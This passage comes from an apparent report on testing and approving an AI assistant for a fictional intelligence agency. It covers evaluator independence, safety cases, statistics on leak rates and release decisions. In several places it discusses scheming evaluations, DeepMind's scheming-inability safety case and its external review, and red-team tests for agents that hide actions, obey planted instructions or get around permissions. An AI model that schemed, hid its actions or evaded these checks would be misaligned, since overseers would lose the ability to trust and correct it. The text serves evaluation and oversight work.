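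A test of cyber capability measures what a model can do at its best. A model that breaks into a well-defended network once in 100 attempts has the ability, and the 99 failures hardly matter. The invented agency needs to know how often its assistant fails, because an assistant that protected secrets in 99 tasks out of 100 would leak 6,000 times a day.

The NSA's designation does not show how often a model would leak in the agency's system, because the benchmark includes no clearance list or partner draft. If only one of two models met the threshold, that model might leak once in 50,000 tasks and the other once in 2,000, or the reverse. The designation also applies to a model, while many leaks start in a search tool or a filter. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift from safety, such as whether a model follows human values, towards security against outside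 threats. Memorandum 11 asks for reliable and controllable systems, but the order's benchmarks do not test for either property.

The designation is still useful because a covered model under an attacker's control could do more damage than a weaker one with the same permissions. The invented agency should therefore give a covered model fewer tools and watch its network more closely. The NSA's staff could also do far more for a deployer than run this benchmark, since they understand intelligence work and hold the clearances, and few organisations know more about how foreign services attack. If the agency can borrow three of them for its red team, it will learn more about its own assistant than it could from any rating of the model.

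### The NSA as judge of its own standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside experts are in a position to catch a mistake. For example, if the benchmark overlooked a new kind of attack, a dangerous model would miss the designation, and the NSA would have to notice its own error.

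The order spreads the work slightly more widely than this suggests, since the Treasury and CISA help build the benchmark and several officials advise on each decision. But they all belong to the same administration, and the director of the NSA makes the final decision. So the objection holds, although "sets the standard" should be "leads in setting the standard".

The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint qualified FFRDCs as outside assessors. It names four:

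- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

All four have experience in AI and cybersecurity and already work with the agencies concerned. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when authorising commercial cloud services. The federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners.

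This would take extra time and resources, which the federation calls manageable because the four centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That is probably true of the money, but time is harder to find. An assessor that spent two weeks on a model would use about half of the 30 days unless it worked alongside the NSA.

A more serious weakness of the proposal is the centres' limited independence from the NSA. They are independent of developers, but the NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and the other three work for the Pentagon, to which the NSA belongs. An assessor funded by the agency it is checking may hesitate to tell that agency it is wrong, so the Institute's centre would be the weakest choice of the four. Publishing how often the assessors disagreed with the NSA, without naming the models, would give outsiders some sign of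 whether the check was working.

The invented agency could hire one of the same centres for a different purpose, to test its assistant's reliability. Preferably, the centre would have had no part in choosing or building the system, and it would report to the agency's director rather than to the office in charge of the rollout.

### The energy laboratories

The energy laboratories can run tests on subjects that almost nobody else is allowed to discuss. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It developed the filter with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic's staff could not have judged all the answers themselves, because knowing which details are dangerous requires secret knowledge.

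An agency whose archive includes nuclear intelligence should ask a laboratory to write some of its test cases. A weapons scientist would immediately stop a draft that combines three unclassified facts about a centrifuge in a way that reveals a secret design, but an ordinary security officer might pass it. The laboratories have no special advantage over the agency's own analysts on drafts that don't involve nuclear intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service, Memorandum 11 also gives the Energy Secretary, among others, a role in working with industry to secure data centres and advanced AI. That work protects a model against theft and tampering but does not measure its leak rate.

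### The Pentagon's test office after the cuts

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, in 1983 because it did not trust the military services to judge their own weapons. The services run most of the tests, while DOT&E approves the plans for major programmes and reports the results to the Defense Secretary and Congress.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its earlier size, and ended its contractor support. He described much of its work as redundant, since the services have their own testers. Defenders of the office replied that the duplication was intentional, because a service that has spent years on a weapon is not a neutral judge of it. The case for a central office is stronger for AI than for most equipment,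 because few testers understand language models and a small central team can advise every service, so that each doesn't have to find its own experts.

DOT&E still publishes rules for operational testing, but it oversees only a small share of the efforts on the fast-track route that GAO examined. The cuts may not explain this, since the fast track already involved less oversight before them. A commander who receives an AI system through that route should not assume that DOT&E has looked at it.

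The hypothetical agency may fall outside the remit of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, but it can still apply the same principle by letting its testers report to someone who did not order the system.

### METR and Apollo

Private evaluators often study problems before governments do. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. Apollo looks for scheming. Their findings help a deployer decide how much freedom to give a model. For instance, if an agent can complete a day's work without help, a hijacked or misaligned one could do a comparable amount of damage before anyone checked on it.

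Both depend on developers for early or deeper access to closed models. A developer can decide how long the evaluators get, which version they see and whether they may publish, so a favourable report is stronger evidence when it states those terms. Apollo also sells its services, which gives it a reason to keep customers happy, though it has reported plenty of bad behaviour in customers' models. A deployer could reduce the problem by paying for the test itself and requiring in the contract that the evaluator send the deployer the results first.

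The October guidance on incidents also recommended independent testing, as Johnson reported, but following it is voluntary. Few evaluators hold the clearances to work on a secret archive. The agency could give an evaluator without clearance the same model and instructions, with an archive of fictional reports. The evaluator could then look for attempts to hide actions or get around permissions, and cleared testers could repeat any worrying case with real documents.

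### What the EU can test

European law gives the European Commission more power than any American institution in the table has. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which customers can adapt to many tasks. If a developer's documents leave doubts about compliance, or there are signs of a serious risk at EU level, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, restrict the model's sale, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

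However, the Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If a European intelligence service built the invented agency's assistant on a commercial model, the Commission could still examine the model that the developer sells to everyone else, but the Act would give it no power to test the assistant, with its archive, filters and partner drafts.

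The exemption does not cover mixed uses, so if a defence ministry also lends a system to the civilian police, the Act applies to the police work. The Act also applies to a waterworks, even though an attack on it would threaten national security, because supplying water is a civilian purpose. AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity is classed as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. A European water company can therefore demand documents that an intelligence service would have to obtain by contract, but it still has to check for itself whether the system closes the right valve.

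## Putting the evidence together and deciding on release

After its tests, the hypothetical agency has leak counts, red-team reports, logs and the developer's files, and it still has to use them to reach a decision. Engineers in dangerous industries do this with an assurance case, a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and the known doubts. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to aircraft, cars and healthcare.

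### What the case contains

The agency's case for its leak limit would have five parts:

- **Claim:** when 20,000 analysts search the archives and draft reports, fewer than 1 task in 10,000 shows material to a reader who is not cleared for it.
- **Argument:** the tested tasks resemble real ones, the checkers catch nearly all leaks, and the assistant behaves in use as it did in tests.
- **Evidence:** the leak counts, the check of the graders against planted leaks, and the comparison of disguised with obvious tests.
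- **Known doubts:** for example, nobody knows how similar one analyst's tasks are to each other. Specialists call such doubts defeaters, because any of them could defeat the argument.
- **Conditions for lapse:** the changes and dates after which nobody may rely on the claim.

Writers often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for placing evidence under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without explaining why the evidence supports that claim. The agency would make the same mistake if it put "no leaks in 30,000 tasks" under the claim about leaks without stating its assumption that the checkers would have noticed paraphrased leaks.

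The case should also describe the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends recording how the system can change over the period the claim covers. If the archive grows by 10,000 documents a week, a claim that covers a year has to allow for about half a million documents that no tester has seen.

Feakins and colleagues point out that safety and security specialists have traditionally written separate cases. The agency needs both. The leak rate in ordinary use may hold for months if the work stays the same, but a finding that attackers failed can go out of date as soon as someone releases a stronger attacking model.

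### Cases written to justify a decision

The main criticism of assurance cases is that people can write them to support a decision they have already made. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". The best-known example is Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost to a mid-air fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. The manufacturer, BAE, produced a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2004, in consultation with the defence company QinetiQ. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems for certification, repeats the finding that a properly prepared case would have prevented the loss.

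The Nimrod case drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel should not meet a source of ignition outside the engine. *DesCert* concludes that designers should avoid features they cannot justify with a short, well-founded argument. This advice suits the agency. To show that the search tool never gives the model a file the partner may not see, the agency needs a short argument and a test of every combination of marking and clearance. If the model can see the file, showing that it will not mention it takes a long argument with many doubts.

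Even honest authors are prone to this failure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the authors are looking for the best argument that the system is safe. It recommends assigning other people to find gaps. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby go further and propose a countercase, a complete argument that the main claim is false. They want this challenge at every step because outside reviewers usually arrive near the end.

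Feakins and colleagues are wary of a similar idea, the risk case, which argues that a system is dangerous. They note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But that rejection is a weak argument against countercases, because risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, whereas a countercase tests one. The agency could give two people from its red team a fortnight to write a countercase, with the same access to the results as the people writing the main case.

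### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It argued that to do this, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet this requirement.

Six reviewers with no role at DeepMind spent about a day a week over three months examining its case that a model was safe because it lacked the abilities needed for scheming. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praise the case as unusually explicit but report gaps that would matter to any deployer. The case did not define "severe harm", and it did not specify whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with tools and memory,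 or which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use it. It also gave no date or observation after which the claim would no longer apply, although developers work to improve some of the abilities that the model was said to lack.

The reviewers also challenged the premise about stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 an error in Knight Capital's trading software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Each failure required only access to a powerful system and a failure of ordinary controls, and neither involved hiding anything. The invented agency's assistant could likewise leak without intending to deceive.

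Barrett and colleagues judged that the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities tested in real use. Some of the stealth tests overlapped, so they provided less evidence than the same number of independent tests would have.

The review has its own bias. The team set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, used a method that one of its members had helped to invent, and had little contact with DeepMind. It also judged the case by the standard for a release decision, though it could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case to make one. Still, any reader can check that the definitions are missing. The review took about four person-months, which an agency could manage for one important system but not for every monthly update.

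### A trial of third-party assurance

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University developed a broader kind of review, which examines how an organisation built a system as well as how the system performs. They wrote interview questions for everyone from managers to users, and a scale for rating each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading". They tested the method on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, interviewing 11 people in all.

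The interviews revealed problems that a test of the model would have missed. Managers had pushed for the tagging tool because the business wanted to show it was doing something with AI. Its designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for", and the firm never deployed it. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and knowledge was lost along the way.

This evidence is early because the researchers were testing their own method, one of the two systems had already closed, and they did not collect data on how well either performed. The trial shows that interviews can uncover bad decisions, but it does not show that assurance makes systems safer. Of the six outside experts consulted, one could not imagine any of their former employers submitting to such a review. Another thought the method was less suited to general-purpose AI, which the hypothetical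 agency is buying.

The lowest of the four final grades is reserved for reviewers who did not get enough access to judge, a feature worth copying straight away. At the agency, an evaluator who never saw the developer's training records could then report that, instead of writing a favourable paragraph about the parts that were available.

### Adding up different kinds of evidence

A test result supports a claim if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose an assistant that stays within the leak limit passes a test 90 per cent of the time, and one that exceeds the limit passes 30 per cent. A pass then triples the odds that the assistant is within the limit. If the odds were even before the test, the probability rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

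Three independent tests of this quality would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to 96 per cent. But suppose all three use the same grading model, which cannot recognise a paraphrase. An assistant that leaks only by paraphrasing will pass all three. In the extreme case where the results always match, three passes provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 75 per cent.

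Barrett and colleagues considered using such numbers in their review but decided against it because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much. The agency should probably follow them and write down, for each pair of tests, what single fault could make both find no problem. Examples are a shared grader, a shared set of documents, or a model that recognises every test. An extra test adds the most evidence when it does not share these faults, even if it is small.

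If the script that obeys every planted instruction gets a restricted file out even once, a route exists, even if 300 attack campaigns have failed. Each claim in the agency's table also has to pass separately, because success on one cannot make up for failure on another.

A severe finding can still be a mistake. Someone may have misread a marking, or the tester may have used an account with the wrong permissions. The agency should hold the release while it investigates, before acting further on the finding.

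### The pilot and four possible decisions

Suppose the invented agency's director runs short of time and replaces the planned shadow mode and eight-week pilot with one week. Two hundred analysts give the assistant 150 tasks each, and officers find no leak in all 30,000.

This result is weaker than it looks because tasks from the same analyst resemble each other. The earlier design effect calculation shows that the pilot supports an upper limit of only about 1 leak in 2,500 tasks. At 600,000 tasks a day, that allows up to about 240 leaks a day, four times the agency's limit. With 2,000 analysts, it allows up to 24. The true number could be zero in both cases, but the director cannot determine that from the pilot.

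| Decision | Leaks a day the evidence allows | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | None from the assistant | No new harm; the only choice if a test has exposed a human source and nobody can repair the fault | The agency keeps its present leaks and missed reports |
| Restrict the tools to searches, for all 20,000 | Depends on the access filter | Engineers can read the filter's rules and test every combination | Analysts lose the drafts; an outdated clearance list can still cause leaks |
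| Widen the pilot to 2,000 analysts | Up to 24 | It produces the missing evidence | The other 18,000 analysts wait |
| Accept the risk in writing and release to all | Up to 240 | Everyone benefits at once, which may matter in a crisis | The people a leak would harm have not agreed to it |

The agency should widen the pilot and restrict the tools at the same time. With 2,000 analysts, the pilot could supply enough evidence within a day, because 21 clean tasks from each would support a leak rate below 1 in 10,000 on the same assumptions. But a single day would miss night shifts, network faults and end-of-month activity, so the pilot runs for four working weeks, or 1.2 million tasks. It passes with at most 40 confirmed leaks, which allows for leaks the checks miss and for similarity between tasks.

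If the assistant really leaks once in 2,500 tasks, the count should pass 40 by about the end of the second day, and the agency would stop. By then it would have had about 50 leaks, compared with nearly 500 from two days of full release. It can reduce the harm further by choosing fully cleared analysts, as in the original plan, although their requests may differ from those of their colleagues.

Drafting for foreign partners stays switched off because the one-week pilot included only enough of these drafts to support an upper limit of about 1 in 100 on the leak rate. At full release, that rate could allow up to 60 leaks a day to other governments. The archive that names human sources also stays disconnected.

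### The dispute over speed

Immediate release is the position closest to official American policy. In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) holds that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". It argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and that commercial models improve too quickly for troops to depend on versions that are months old. It also argues that small teams learn faster from use in the field, with feedback in days, than from central planning.

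The strategy therefore makes its 30-day deadline for new models a main criterion for buying them, and it lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that in September the Pentagon's top AI officer rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament". That remark concerns the pace of AI development, though, and a country can develop AI quickly and still test a particular assistant before connecting it to secret information.

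Critics such as Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal, but object that the capacity to evaluate has not grown to match. On 1 May the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most secret networks to eight, without a comparable increase in evaluation staff or facilities. It also missed its July deadline for showing results from its priority projects. The delay suggests that testing was not the only thing slowing the projects down, though it doesn't prove that removing barriers failed, since projects run late for many reasons.

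CNAS argues from the strategy's own goal that, as models become more capable, trust will limit their usefulness, and the country that can deploy systems it can rely on will have the advantage. An untested assistant won't speed up work much if analysts avoid it. This argument is plausible, but it is a forecast. Distrust has not yet prevented wide use of AI for everyday work, as shown by the figure in Graham's headline of more than 2 million users of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in one week.

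Practice has been more cautious than the slogan in at least one case. The Pentagon added ChatGPT to its tools for unclassified work in August only after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Oversight of responsible use looks weaker, because the office in charge of it had filled three of its ten positions by February, according to a GAO review described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

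Memorandum 11, which followed in June, calls for both speed and assurance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) observes that this assumes the two can proceed in parallel. They can for some tests, such as shadow mode, but the agency needs the results of the attack campaigns before outside documents and secret files reach the same model.

The strategy is right that delay does harm and that testers seldom record it. Its general answer cannot determine whether a particular tool should be released, because the balance between the harm of waiting and the risk of release differs between a tool that schedules lorries and one that reads informants' reports. The public text also requires measures of how fast the department deploys AI, how much people use it and what it does for missions, but not of how often it fails.

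### Putting a number on delay

The agency can measure what it would lose by waiting and give a margin of error, as it would for any other claim. Suppose that during the one-week pilot, the assistant helped one analyst find an important report that would otherwise have gone unread. The 200 analysts worked a total of 1,000 days, so the benefit is about one report per 1,000 analyst-days. If 18,000 analysts wait four weeks, they will work 360,000 days without the assistant and miss about 360 important reports.

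Releasing to those 18,000 now could cause up to 216 more leaks a day, or 4,320 over the same four weeks. On these figures, waiting is better if an average leak does more than a twelfth of the harm of a missed report. If the assistant leaks exactly at the agency's limit, the four-week total falls to 1,080 and the threshold rises to a third.

Both sides of the comparison are uncertain. A benefit estimated from one event could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 2,000 missed reports. The director might reasonably decide either way, but would have to write down how bad a leak is compared with a missed report. Others could then dispute that judgement, which they could not do if the director wrote only that "speed matters".

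The calculation also shows that the agency need not give every team access at the same time. For the desk that warns of attacks, one missed report may be worse than hundreds of leaks, so that desk can be among the first 2,000 users while teams with less urgent work wait.

British safety law formally allows for this reasoning. The person responsible must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop when the sacrifice needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A four-week delay might be grossly disproportionate during a war, but that is harder to argue in ordinary times.

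### Who signs and what reopens the decision

At the invented agency, the director should be the risk owner, which is safety engineers' term for the person who accepts the remaining risk. The White House's Memorandum 11 also makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for lawful use, although Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum names no office to carry out the assurance work. The rollout manager writes the case, and the head of testing signs a separate statement that the case includes every result. Neither can accept the risk on the director's behalf.

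The director's signature means little if they have not understood the case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* treats decision-makers' understanding as something reviewers can assess. Before signing, the director could explain to the people who wrote the countercase why 30,000 clean tasks do not support a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000. The meeting should continue until the director can explain this correctly.

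The record needs to be short enough to read and complete enough for an inspector to reconstruct the decision. It contains:

- the claim, the permitted uses and the version of every component
- every test result, including runs that the testers abandoned
- each open doubt, with the name of the person working on it
- the leaks a day that the evidence allows, and the estimated cost of delay
- objections from anyone who disagreed, in their own words
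- the date on which approval ends.

The conditions under which the approval lapses should be stated as precisely as the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes linking claims to live measurements, so that the safety case changes when the measurements do. The agency can do this with the leak counts it already monitors. A person has to watch for the other conditions, such as a new archive, a new group of users, or an incident elsewhere involving the same model. These conditions should also include the discovery that a test was faulty. If an officer finds that the grader never recognised paraphrases, the approval is no longer supported, even though the assistant has not changed.

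The case for release has to be reviewed whenever the model changes. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) describes a game in which three AI agents contribute to a common fund, and a rule decides who is eliminated if they fall short. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest of five rules for Gemini 3 Pro, with 9 per cent of agents lost on average, but the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, with 58 per cent lost. The game is very different from document search, but it shows that a safeguard tested with one model can fail with another.

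When the model changes, the agency repeats the tests its update plan requires. The director must then sign again, because the first signature covers only the version named in the record.
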